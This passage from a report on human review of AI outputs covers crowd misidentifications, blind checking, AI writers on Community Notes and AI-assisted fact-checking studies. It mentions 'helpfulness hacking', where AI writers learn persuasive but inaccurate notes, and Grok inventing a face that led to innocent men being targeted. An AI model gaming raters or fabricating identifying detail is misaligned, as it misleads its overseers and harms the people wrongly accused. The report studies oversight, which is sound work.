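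The Blaze also wrote that "several intelligence sources" had confirmed its work. CBS News' *How an innocent woman's name was tied* reports that the office of the Director of National Intelligence had drafted a memo naming the officer after a tip from a person affiliated with a media organisation. The officer later sued, and according to The Bulwark's *Lawsuit*, she alleges that Baker took the claim to that office. She also alleges that FBI agents searched her home on 6 November with bomb-sniffing dogs and a helicopter overhead. Two days later, the Blaze reported that law enforcement officers appeared to be watching her house. If her account is right, the Blaze's own accusation prompted the law enforcement activity that it then presented as supporting evidence.

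The Daily Beast reported that two Republican members of Congress, Thomas Massie and Barry Loudermilk, promoted the story, as did Kari Lake, a Trump appointee. The FBI's deputy director soon called some of the reporting "grossly inaccurate".

The bomber was on camera between 7:54 and 8:16 pm, so the obvious thing to check was where the officer had been then. Sources told CBS News that she had a video of herself playing with her puppies at that time, and the FBI ruled her out. The Blaze story mentions requests for comment to the Capitol Police, the FBI and the Justice Department, but none to her.

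The Blaze retracted the story only after the FBI arrested a Virginia man on 4 December. In the retraction, it said that the sources stood by their information, but it didn't explain how the match had gone wrong. The Blaze has since fired Baker, who still defends the story. The Blaze's lawyer told the Washington Examiner, in *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze* (2026), that the officer had been under FBI surveillance and had failed a lie-detector test before publication. That is weak support for the story if the FBI was interested in her because of Baker's claim.

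The FBI instead used phone, purchase and licence plate records to find the man it arrested. Washington Examiner's *FBI unraveled Jan. 6 pipe bombs case using new software* reports that investigators finally managed to read old phone data, and found a phone whose movements matched those of the person in the footage. They then checked the owner's bank and card records for purchases of bomb parts. A licence plate reader had also recorded his car nearby that evening, according to Michigan Public (2025), and investigators looked at 233,000 purchases of one type of pipe cap.

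These records existed before anyone suspected him, and a mistake in one wouldn't cause a mistake in the others. He has pleaded not guilty, however, and no court has tested the evidence. ABC News' *Trial for alleged Jan. 6 pipe bomber set for February* (2026) gives the trial date as 16 February 2027. The officer's alibi doesn't depend on the verdict.

### A student and a grey Nissan at Brown University

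On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students at Brown University and injured nine other people. The police, too, at first detained the wrong man, but they released him when the evidence changed. Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, said the evidence "now points in a different direction", according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Shooter Manhunt at Brown Resets After Detainee Release* (2025).

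On 15 December an account on X posted the name of a Palestinian student at Brown, with his picture beside a police photograph of the suspect. Cercone (2025), in *Brown University shooting*, reports that other users then claimed that the student's walk matched the gunman's, or that police had already identified him. When people noticed that Brown had taken down web pages that mentioned him, accounts with millions of followers presented the removals as suspicious.

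Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* reported that, according to the student's lawyers, the pages were taken down as a precaution after influencers began attacking him. Cercone couldn't establish exactly when the pages came down. If the lawyers are right, the accusation produced the evidence used to support it, as may have happened in the Blaze case. Even if they are wrong, a university might remove a page for many reasons, as Neronha told reporters on 16 December. He added that if the name meant anything to the investigation, the police would be out looking for that person.

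The accusations continued anyway. Harmeet Dhillon, a senior Justice Department official, spread the claim about the deleted pages, and a well-known investor called the student "very likely" the killer. The student received death threats. His whereabouts during the shooting could have settled the matter, and his lawyers said they had answered the authorities' questions about that. Most people dropped the claim only after 18 December, when police announced that they had found the gunman, Claudio Neves Valente, dead in New Hampshire. The user who first posted the student's name then told him, "I never said it was you. I said you fit the description".

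A Reddit post helped police find Neves Valente. WUNC's *A Reddit post helped find MIT and Brown shooting suspect* (2025) quotes the post's advice to look into "a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental". The poster, whom police call John, had come across Neves Valente several times before the attack, and described where the car had been parked. According to GBH (2025), other users urged him to tell the FBI, and he said he had.

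An anonymous tip on 16 December pointed police to the post, and John spoke to officers the next day. PBS reports that police combined his information with other witness accounts and evidence to confirm that the suspect had rented the car from a company in Boston. Connecticut Public (2025) published a licence plate reader's photograph of the car. Fortune (2025) contrasts this case with one in 2013, when Reddit users accused a Brown student. It also reports that the mayor of Providence wanted John to get the whole $50,000 reward.

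John had met one man behaving oddly near the scene and later recognised him in the pictures police released. This left far fewer chances for a false match than searching through thousands of faces for a resemblance. He also described a car instead of naming a person, so police could check his description against rental records and cameras without trusting his judgment. If he had been wrong, the main harm would probably have been some wasted police time.

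Giving information to the authorities isn't enough on its own. The former officer alleges that Baker also took his claim to officials, and that this led to armed agents searching her home. John reported something he had seen, while Baker reported a conclusion he had drawn from a resemblance. John's tip is famous because it worked, but police receive many first-hand reports that lead nowhere, and some 600 tips hadn't solved the pipe-bomb case.

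### A generated face in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reports that X users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" him, and Grok apparently generated a picture of a man without a mask.

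Software can't recover a mouth and jaw that the camera never recorded. An image generator makes up plausible ones, so the result is one of many faces that would fit the visible part. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who also examined the Evin Prison clip, told NPR that an enhanced image may be clear but "devoid of reality" as a means of identifying someone. Asking for the unmasked face several times would probably have produced several different men and easily exposed the problem.

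A name began to circulate with the picture that evening, and NPR couldn't determine where it had come from. By the next morning, people were directing their anger at two or more men with that name. One was a newspaper publisher. Another, who owned a gun shop in Missouri, said he didn't live in Minnesota, didn't work for ICE, and had 20 inches of hair. Several news organisations, including NPR, later identified the agent as someone else.

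The AI Incident Database, in *Incident 1334*, also records the case, but its only source is NPR's report, so it adds no independent support.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Evidence for the name | Who repeated it | What could have refuted it | How the correction came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2013 | Resemblance to an FBI photograph, and a false claim about police radio | Twitter users and journalists | The radio recording, or evidence of where he had been since March | The FBI cleared him the next day |
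| Pipe bombs, 2025 | A similar walk, and a neighbour's transit card | Members of Congress and a Trump appointee | Her whereabouts that evening | Alibi video, then a retraction about four weeks after publication |
| Brown, 2025 | Resemblance to a police photograph, and deleted web pages | Influencers and a Justice Department official | His whereabouts that day | The attorney general's warning the next day, then the discovery of the gunman |
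| Minneapolis, 2026 | A generated face, and a name of unknown origin | Users of X and other social media | A second generated face, or the men's jobs and homes | News organisations identified the agent |

In the first three cases, people settled on a candidate before they had a way to test the identification. A Reddit user, a reporter and an X user each noticed a resemblance, and the evidence that followed was mostly further resemblances. In Minneapolis, people started with a face and then attached a name to it. Nobody began by asking where the candidates had been at the time, which would have ruled out most of the wrong people.

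People then counted repetition as confirmation. When a classmate sees the same likeness, two analysts watch the same video and an influencer shares the same pair of photographs, they add little to the first person's impression. An accusation can also cause events that accusers may take as new evidence, such as police appearing at a house or a university removing a page.

Speed made this worse in three of the cases. Axios argues that platforms reward "speed and outrage" and that corrections seldom reach as many people as the original claims. But taking more time doesn't prevent mistakes by itself. The Blaze approached intelligence officials about two weeks before it published, so it had enough time to ask the woman where she had been.

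None of the accusers seems to have decided in advance what would make them drop the name, so they could explain away each piece of contrary evidence. The Reddit forum had a rule that should have prevented the accusation, but nobody enforced it.

These are well-known failures, so they can't show how often groups name the wrong person. Some of their features may also be present when a group gets the name right. The cases are better evidence of which checks were missing, because in each one a fairly simple question would have cast serious doubt on the name.

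### When people and AI assistants review an AI output

No published study seems to have measured whether groups of people with AI assistants make this kind of mistake when reviewing an AI system's work. Several parts of the mechanism could plausibly recur there, because they don't depend on a crime or on social media.

False matches are the clearest example. Suppose reviewers use an AI monitor to search 100,000 actions by a coding agent for a single act of sabotage, and the monitor flags 1 harmless action in 1,000. They will get about 100 false alarms. If they pick the most suspicious one and then look for a motive, they will be acting much as the Reddit users did. Similarly, if an assistant searches 100,000 papers for support for a false sentence, and 1 unrelated paper in 1,000 seems to support it at a glance, the assistant can cite about 100 papers for that sentence.

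An AI output usually states a conclusion, so reviewers also have a candidate answer before they have decided how to test it. One reviewer might write that a figure looks right, and a second might paste that comment into an assistant and ask whether it is correct. The assistant might then report that the reviewers have confirmed the figure, although nobody has opened the source. Reviewers can create evidence by accident, too. If one of them questions a citation and the system deletes it, the next may take the deletion as proof that the source was bad.

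AI assistants can add details that nobody observed, as Grok did when it invented a jaw in the Minneapolis case. An assistant asked to clean up a blurred chart may similarly invent the numbers on its axis. Reviewers can guard against this by keeping the original beside the enhanced version and using only what appears in both.

John's post suggests that reviewers pass on observations that anyone with the document can test, such as "The report lists 412 patients, but the second page of the trial lists 214." Others can only accept or reject a verdict like "This section seems unreliable." Reviewers can also agree beforehand on what would make them reject the output and who has the authority to stop the review.

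Other parts of the four cases are specific to public accusation. Followers and political loyalties gave people reasons to keep repeating a name, and a publisher facing a lawsuit has reasons not to admit a mistake. A private review usually has neither problem, although deadlines and commercial pressure may have similar effects. Reviewers can fairly easily revisit a decision about a spreadsheet if they find an error before anyone relies on it, whereas a retraction doesn't undo death threats or an armed search. An output that accuses a real person can lead to the same irreversible harm, so reviewers should have much stronger evidence before they accept a name than before they accept most other claims.

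## Dividing the work and checking it independently

Many Reddit users searched for the Boston bombers, but nobody divided the work among them or checked a name before it spread. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist whose team had won a contest to find people from their photographs, said in Scientific American's *Crowdsourcing in Manhunts Can Work* that involving too many people "might actually make things worse". Other researchers have tried to make crowds more useful by having an expert split an investigation into parts that less skilled people can do, then combine their answers. An overseer with several helpers and a long AI output to check would have to do much the same.

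### Thirty students and five professionals

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried this arrangement, which they call OSINT Research Studios, in a university course in autumn 2021. Thirty computer science students spent half the semester learning five types of task: discovery, source analysis, fact-checking, image analysis and geolocation. They then helped a fact-checker, a police officer, a human rights investigator and two journalists with real investigations, in one 75-minute session each.

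The fact-checker brought an Instagram clip that made Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, appear responsible for the HIV/AIDS epidemic, and split the problem into questions. Had anyone doctored the clip? Where, when and why was Fauci speaking, and what was he talking about? Who ran the Instagram account? Had anyone already checked the video?

The students worked in eight small teams and entered their findings in an online form. The answers appeared in a shared spreadsheet, where the professionals could comment while the teams were still searching. In one comment, a professional asked how a team knew when a video was shot, since the date in the spreadsheet was 9 October and the YouTube upload date was 15 October. The professionals commented on 112 of the 196 submissions.

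Afterwards the professionals rated how useful each type of task was to their own investigations, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.76. Geolocation got 3, and discovery got 2.4, partly because collecting a lot of material that nobody can verify is counterproductive. These ratings measure whether the researchers had picked the right tasks. The study didn't test whether the students' answers were correct, and it had no comparison group.

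The professionals were generally enthusiastic about the results too. The police officer received 29 submissions in a session, compared with 15 leads from an earlier appeal to the public. But the professionals said that only a fraction of submissions were exactly what they needed, and some students had pasted in news articles without checking the sources. The students' average scores for their own work were between 1.67 and 1.93 out of 2 and barely changed over the semester.

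The clearest benefit of supervision was safety. The police officer was looking for traces of a murder suspect, but he didn't tell the students who the suspect was. He asked them to find pictures of a certain mountain range, taken between certain dates, that showed people or vehicles. A student who made a mistake would waste a few minutes of the officer's time but couldn't accuse an innocent person, because the students had no suspect to match to the pictures.

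Supervision also created a bottleneck. One journalist received 71 submissions in a session and found it hard to give feedback quickly enough. He thought the sessions could run to two hours, but a whole working day would exhaust the expert.

### GroundTruth and CrowdSolve

Geolocation is easier to divide than most investigations because a map can be split into areas that people check separately. *GroundTruth* (Venkatagiri, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which an expert marks a search area and a crowd of novices examines different parts of the satellite imagery at the same time. The expert then reviews the combined results and decides whether any place matches.

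Novices find it hard to imagine how a street-level scene would look from above, so the expert draws an aerial diagram of it. *Geolocating Images with Crowdsourcing and Diagramming* reports an experiment with 540 people in which diagrams worked significantly better than ground-level photographs, and crowds using them could halve the search area before an expert stepped in. The diagram also lets an investigator keep a confidential or disturbing photograph private.

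Halving the area helps only if the right place is in the half that remains. Suppose each novice keeps the right square 80% of the time and wrongly keeps 30% of the others. With one novice per square, the expert has about 30% of the area left to search but a 20% chance of having lost the right place. If three novices examine every square separately, and the expert keeps any square that at least one of them kept, the chance of losing the right place falls to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but the area left to search rises to about 66%. Both figures assume that the novices make unrelated mistakes. If the diagram has the road on the wrong side of the river, all three may reject the right square.

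*CrowdSolve: Supporting and Transforming High-Stakes Investigations with Expert-Led Crowdsourcing*, by Venkatagiri, Gautam and Luther, describes how amateurs worked on a much messier problem under expert direction. Over four days, more than 250 amateurs and eight law enforcement experts worked on two murder cases that were decades old. The experts provided training, feedback and paper case files, and the organisers tightly controlled who could see the information. The researchers found that the experts enabled the amateurs to generate useful leads.

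A lead is a suggestion for the police to follow up, so it can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. In Boston, such suggestions went straight to the public. CrowdSolve made this much less likely by controlling the information, but that control probably also made some errors harder to find. If a case file contains a mistake, all 250 people reading it may repeat the mistake, and nobody outside the room can point it out.

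### Errors that span the parts

Invented cases can test whether divided work reaches the right answer. In *CrowdIA*, Li, Luther and North split mysteries into a series of linked steps and gave each worker only part of the information. Without an expert in charge, the crowds solved two mysteries and came within one step of solving a third. This is encouraging, but three puzzles with tidy solutions are a limited test, because real evidence may not contain the answer.

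Even when every worker gets their part right, the conclusion can be wrong. In the Fauci example, one team could correctly report that nobody had doctored the clip, and another could correctly name the event, but the clip might still mislead people because somebody had cut it just before Fauci explained what he meant. To notice this, someone has to compare the post's claim with the whole speech.

The same thing can happen with an AI-written report. Suppose a report says new bus lanes cut journey times by 20%, from 50 minutes to 40. One checker finds the 50 in a survey from before the change, another finds the 40 in a later survey, and a third confirms the arithmetic. All three are right, but the earlier survey covered only the rush hour and the later one covered the whole day, so the comparison doesn't show that the bus lanes shortened journeys.

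None of the checkers had a reason to look for this. An overseer can make it easier to find by asking them to record the conditions attached to each fact, such as its date, its units and the people it covers. Somebody with the authority to reopen approved parts then has to compare those conditions across the report. This person needs enough time to do it properly, which the journalist with 71 submissions didn't have.

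Small error rates also add up. If a report has 20 parts and each checker is right 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 verdicts are right is about 36%, assuming the mistakes are unrelated. So the parts need a second check.

### A second checker who doesn't know the first answer

A second check is blind if the person doing it doesn't know what the first person concluded. The case of Brandon Mayfield shows what can happen when a check isn't blind.

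On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, which searched a database covering tens of millions of people. The search returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner decided that the print belonged to the fourth candidate, an Oregon lawyer named Mayfield. Another examiner and the head of the unit agreed.

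In April, Spanish police reported that their own comparison found no match, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, a court-appointed expert also declared a match. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched the print to an Algerian man.

The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006. The two prints were unusually alike, and a search through so many people is likely to turn up a close false match. But the review also found that the examiners had reasoned backwards. After seeing Mayfield's print, they began to find its details in unclear parts of the print from the bag. The examiners who checked the match knew that a colleague had already declared it, so the four experts' agreement was much weaker evidence than four separate examinations would have been.

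Dror, Charlton and Péron used the case in an experiment, *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). Five experienced examiners each received a pair of prints that they had personally declared a match about five years earlier. This time, a colleague told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. Three now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one gave the same answer as before. Five people is a tiny sample, and few reviewers are told anything so leading, but the experiment suggests that knowing somebody else's verdict can affect what even an expert sees.

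The best evidence on how much a separate check catches comes from a larger study by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. When the prints came from different people, examiners wrongly declared a match 0.1% of the time, and no two of them made this mistake on the same pair. A second examiner working separately would therefore probably have caught every false match. Examiners also missed 7.5% of true matches, and separate checks would have caught most of these. Blind checking could still miss some errors, because some prints may be so alike that two examiners independently make the same mistake.

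A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence that review is working, because a reviewer who accepts more of the checker's mistakes will agree more often. Suppose a checker makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 claims. A blind reviewer repeats one of them, while a reviewer who has seen the checker's answers accepts seven. If neither makes any new mistakes, the blind reviewer agrees with 99.1% of the answers and the other with 99.7%.

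Volunteers help Bellingcat and the Syrian Archive, a project of the human rights organisation Mnemonic, to collect and verify material. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that such collaborations have had little structure. A second review in this field is not necessarily blind. When a group publishes its coordinates and working, anyone can repeat the check, but they see the conclusion before they start, as the New Lines writer did in Minab.

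A blind check takes much longer than checking a proposed place if the reviewer has to search from the beginning. One compromise is to give the reviewer five possible places, including the first person's answer, and ask which one matches, if any. The reviewer still only has to compare pictures, but can't simply approve the expected answer.

For an AI output, the first opinion is usually the AI's own. A reviewer who reads "The trial enrolled 412 patients" and then opens the trial report is looking for 412, and may stop at the first table that contains it. Somebody else could instead ask the reviewer how many patients the trial enrolled, without showing them the AI's figure, and then compare the two answers. This works well for figures, dates and names. It is harder for a long argument, because the reviewer has to read the argument to look for flaws in it.

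### How Community Notes uses disagreement

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, organises review on a much larger scale. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other tend to find it helpful.

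Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the centre of the system, which predicts each rating:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates all of these from past ratings. It has no data on anyone's politics, but the viewpoint number matches the political left and right fairly closely. The last term accounts for support that comes from only one side, so the helpfulness score reflects support from both.

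In an invented example, 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The first two terms add up to 0.4 for everyone.

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Average of all 100 | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| Bridging note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.4 |

The partisan note would win a simple vote. Its helpfulness score is lower because a slant of 0.4 explains most of its support: 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0 for one group, and 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the other. The real algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

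This is a different kind of independence from a blind check. It protects against political bias, which people on opposite sides are unlikely to share, but less so against nonpolitical mistakes, such as a wrong date that sounds plausible to everyone. Raters may also read several notes on a post before rating any, so one note can influence how they judge another.

### AI writers and human raters

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, proposed letting AI systems write notes alongside people but having only people rate the notes. They connected the idea to scalable oversight and suggested that AI assistants could help raters by debating a note's merits. They also warned about overloading raters and about "helpfulness hacking", in which AI systems learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes.

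X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how the system limits what raters have to read. A new AI writer starts with test notes that nobody rates. In its latest 50, at least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. Another model also predicts whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its record:

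hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

An account with a 10% hit rate can publish up to 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% hit rate can publish up to 500, so an operator gains little from flooding the raters with poor notes. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

AI writers' share of the notes grew quickly. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible to the public each day. By May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. In June, X's own Community Writer alone wrote 52% of the notes that raters found helpful, according to Miller and colleagues, who run it. The number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in the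 year to September 2026.

The studies disagree about whether AI notes do better than human ones:

| | Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer's notes and human notes on the same set of posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first row comes from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by R Street, a US think tank. It also found that raters judged 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful, counting only notes that received a verdict. But AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) reduced this problem by comparing their own AI writer's notes with human notes on the same posts. The human notes were shown more often.

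Timing probably explains much of that result. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's, and earlier notes collect more ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18). The difference in how many notes of each kind would have been shown was not statistically significant. So raters probably liked the AI notes somewhat more, but by a smaller margin than the R Street figures suggest.

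In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes had no verdict because they were still waiting for enough ratings or enough agreement. The Community Writer tries to save raters' time by deleting notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. These deletions also make verdict figures harder to interpret, because a writer that withdraws unpopular notes early will have fewer recorded rejections.

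### Drafts that people help to revise

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI system drafts and then revises using people's suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Later versions were rated more helpful on average, though many notes got worse before they got better. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim were among those linked to the largest improvements.

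Despite this, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. De and colleagues point to a lack of raters. The typical collaborative note had five raters, while the typical human note had 23. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so most people who had found a fault never said whether the revision fixed it.

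New raters can give a fresh opinion of the revised note, but they may not know what was wrong with the old one. A reviewer of an AI-written report could get both checks by asking the person who found a mistake to confirm the correction and someone else to read the new version without seeing the earlier comments. Almost half the suggestions on collaborative notes contained nothing anyone could verify, so asking for a source with each objection would also help.

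### Helpful notes and accurate notes

None of these studies measured whether the AI notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that was before AI writers joined.

Li and Bakker looked at the reasons raters gave and found that they were more likely to praise the sources in AI notes than in human notes, and less likely to call the AI notes biased or speculative. But there was no sign that raters found fewer factual errors in the AI notes. Among critical ratings, 24.0% marked the AI notes as incorrect, compared with 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters also complained more often that an AI note wasn't needed, for instance because the post was a joke.

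This matters more as AI writers learn from the ratings. X has trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people previously found helpful, and another model rejects drafts that raters are unlikely to approve. As in the earlier example of the 30 wrong answers, this training doesn't penalize mistakes that raters overlook. The Community Writer has some protection against this. For example, if a note says that a video is old, one check compares screenshots and requires the cited source to show exactly the same footage, although this check also relies on an AI system's judgment.

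In October 2025, an AI-drafted note wrongly said that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Human raters never approved the note, so X never showed it to the public. But contributors could see the draft, screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, according to CJR. CrowdSolve's organisers had limited this risk by controlling who saw unfinished work, which is difficult when anyone can apply to be a reviewer.

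AI notes may also reduce the number of separate opinions. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had only AI-written ones. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That is plausible, but people may also have stopped researching the post once they had a finished note to rate. Rating a note takes less work than researching the post and is less likely to reveal something the note left out.

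X could find out how often raters approve false notes by asking professional fact-checkers to research the posts behind a random sample of the notes it has shown. Two fact-checkers would research each post without seeing the note, its ratings or each other's answers. Someone would then compare their findings with the note. Checking every note this way would be too slow, but checking a few hundred would give a useful estimate and show whether equally rated AI and human notes are also equally accurate.

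## Which forms of AI help make human checkers more accurate

An AI assistant for Community Notes raters or other human checkers could search for sources, quote the relevant passages, explain what they imply or give a verdict. The more of this work it does, the more the checker depends on it being right. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept an assistant's wrong answer but would have done better without the assistant.

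### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of help on a realistic task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three people trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the correct answer.

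The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the sentences in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotes.
4. Explain whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotes.
5. Give a verdict on the sentence, which is accurate only if every claim in it is.

A separate program rejected any output whose quotes didn't appear word for word in the search results, so the model couldn't invent a quotation.

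This AI rater gave the correct verdict on 87.7% of the sentences. For comparison, 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, checked the same sentences by searching the web themselves. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote among the people who rated each sentence, usually five or six, was right 80.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, without explaining the difference, but the AI was ahead either way.)

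### Sending uncertain cases to people

An AI rater that is better than people overall may still be worse on some cases. Hybridization tries to use the AI's confidence to find those cases and send them to people.

To measure confidence, Jain and colleagues ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded the outputs that failed the format check, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became its confidence. For example, agreement among 30 of 33 outputs gave a confidence of 91%, and agreement among 19 gave 58%. The AI's verdict stood if its confidence was above 62%. Otherwise, the people's majority vote replaced it.

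This rule sent 280 sentences to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, or about 169 sentences against 200. The improvement in overall accuracy is:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Here the gain is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The formula also shows that routing cases to people helps only if the AI is less accurate than they are on those cases, as it was in this experiment. It isn't enough for the AI to be unsure, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too.

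The researchers picked 62% because it was among the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on these same sentences. They had no separate set to test it on, so part of the gain may be luck. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Comparing nine kinds of help

The study then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences on which its own verdicts were worse than theirs. Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, checked sentences with no AI help or with one of nine selections from the AI's output. Everyone could search the web. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings for some of these groups.

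| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| All of these plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help | No significant change |
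| Two outputs arguing opposite verdicts (debate) | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row. By that estimate, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right less than half the time when the verdict was wrong, while unaided people were right about three times in five on the same sentences. People also relied too much on the AI when they saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. Seeing only a verdict also lowered accuracy when the verdict was wrong, but that drop could be due to chance.

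Search results with quotes were the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. People who saw them benefited from the AI's searching but had to reach their own conclusion. However, "wrong" in these experiments refers only to the AI's final verdict. The AI may have found good evidence and misread it, in which case people could do well just by reading the quotes. The result doesn't show that people would notice if the quotes were misleading.

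The statistical evidence for the overall improvement is also fairly weak. If quotes had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 67.3% and 73.3% would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help, so one such result is not very surprising. They then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotes. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and using it in the hybrid system raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

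Debate did not make raters more accurate. They saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right, so raters may have ignored the arguments. The two outputs together were twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, so a shorter debate or a model trained for it might have worked better.

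Jain and colleagues also offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus improved unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but it didn't reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Those raters seem to have relied on the AI because they found it convincing, not because they were careless.

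### Practised raters

Many of the same people took part in a later wave, and by then they were much better at the task. Their unaided individual ratings were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the quotes no longer made a measurable difference. People who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided people (74.1%).

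| Who decided the 280 uncertain sentences | First ratings | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| People without help, majority vote | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotes, majority vote | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| People who saw everything, majority vote | – | 88.9% |

These figures are for the whole hybrid system on all 1,918 sentences. The two-point gain from quotes in the first column is probably too high. The people who saw the quotes rated later than the unaided group, and some had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for some of their advantage. In the later wave, the groups rated at the same time, and the gain was only 0.2 points.

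This matters for open-source investigators, who probably resemble the practised raters more than the new ones. Prolific raters don't check facts for a living, and Jain and colleagues hadn't selected them for their ability to do so. An investigator who already knows how to find a good source may save time when an assistant collects quotes, but may not become more accurate, and a confident verdict could make them less so. (Even the time saving is uncertain, because every kind of help made the raters slower.)

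The task was also narrower than most investigations. Raters judged one sentence at a time, so they could not catch a misleading comparison between accurate figures, as in the bus-lane example. The reference labels came from people, so if an AI found evidence that all three labellers had missed, its correct answer would have been marked wrong. Much better models have since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro. A newer AI rater would probably make fewer mistakes for ordinary raters to correct, and labelling errors would make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

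### The same methods on other tasks

Two follow-up studies, which share a lead researcher with the DeepMind experiments, found much less benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception in conversations. Hybridization raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

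On the questions where the model was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they weren't, so people mostly improved by adopting correct suggestions.

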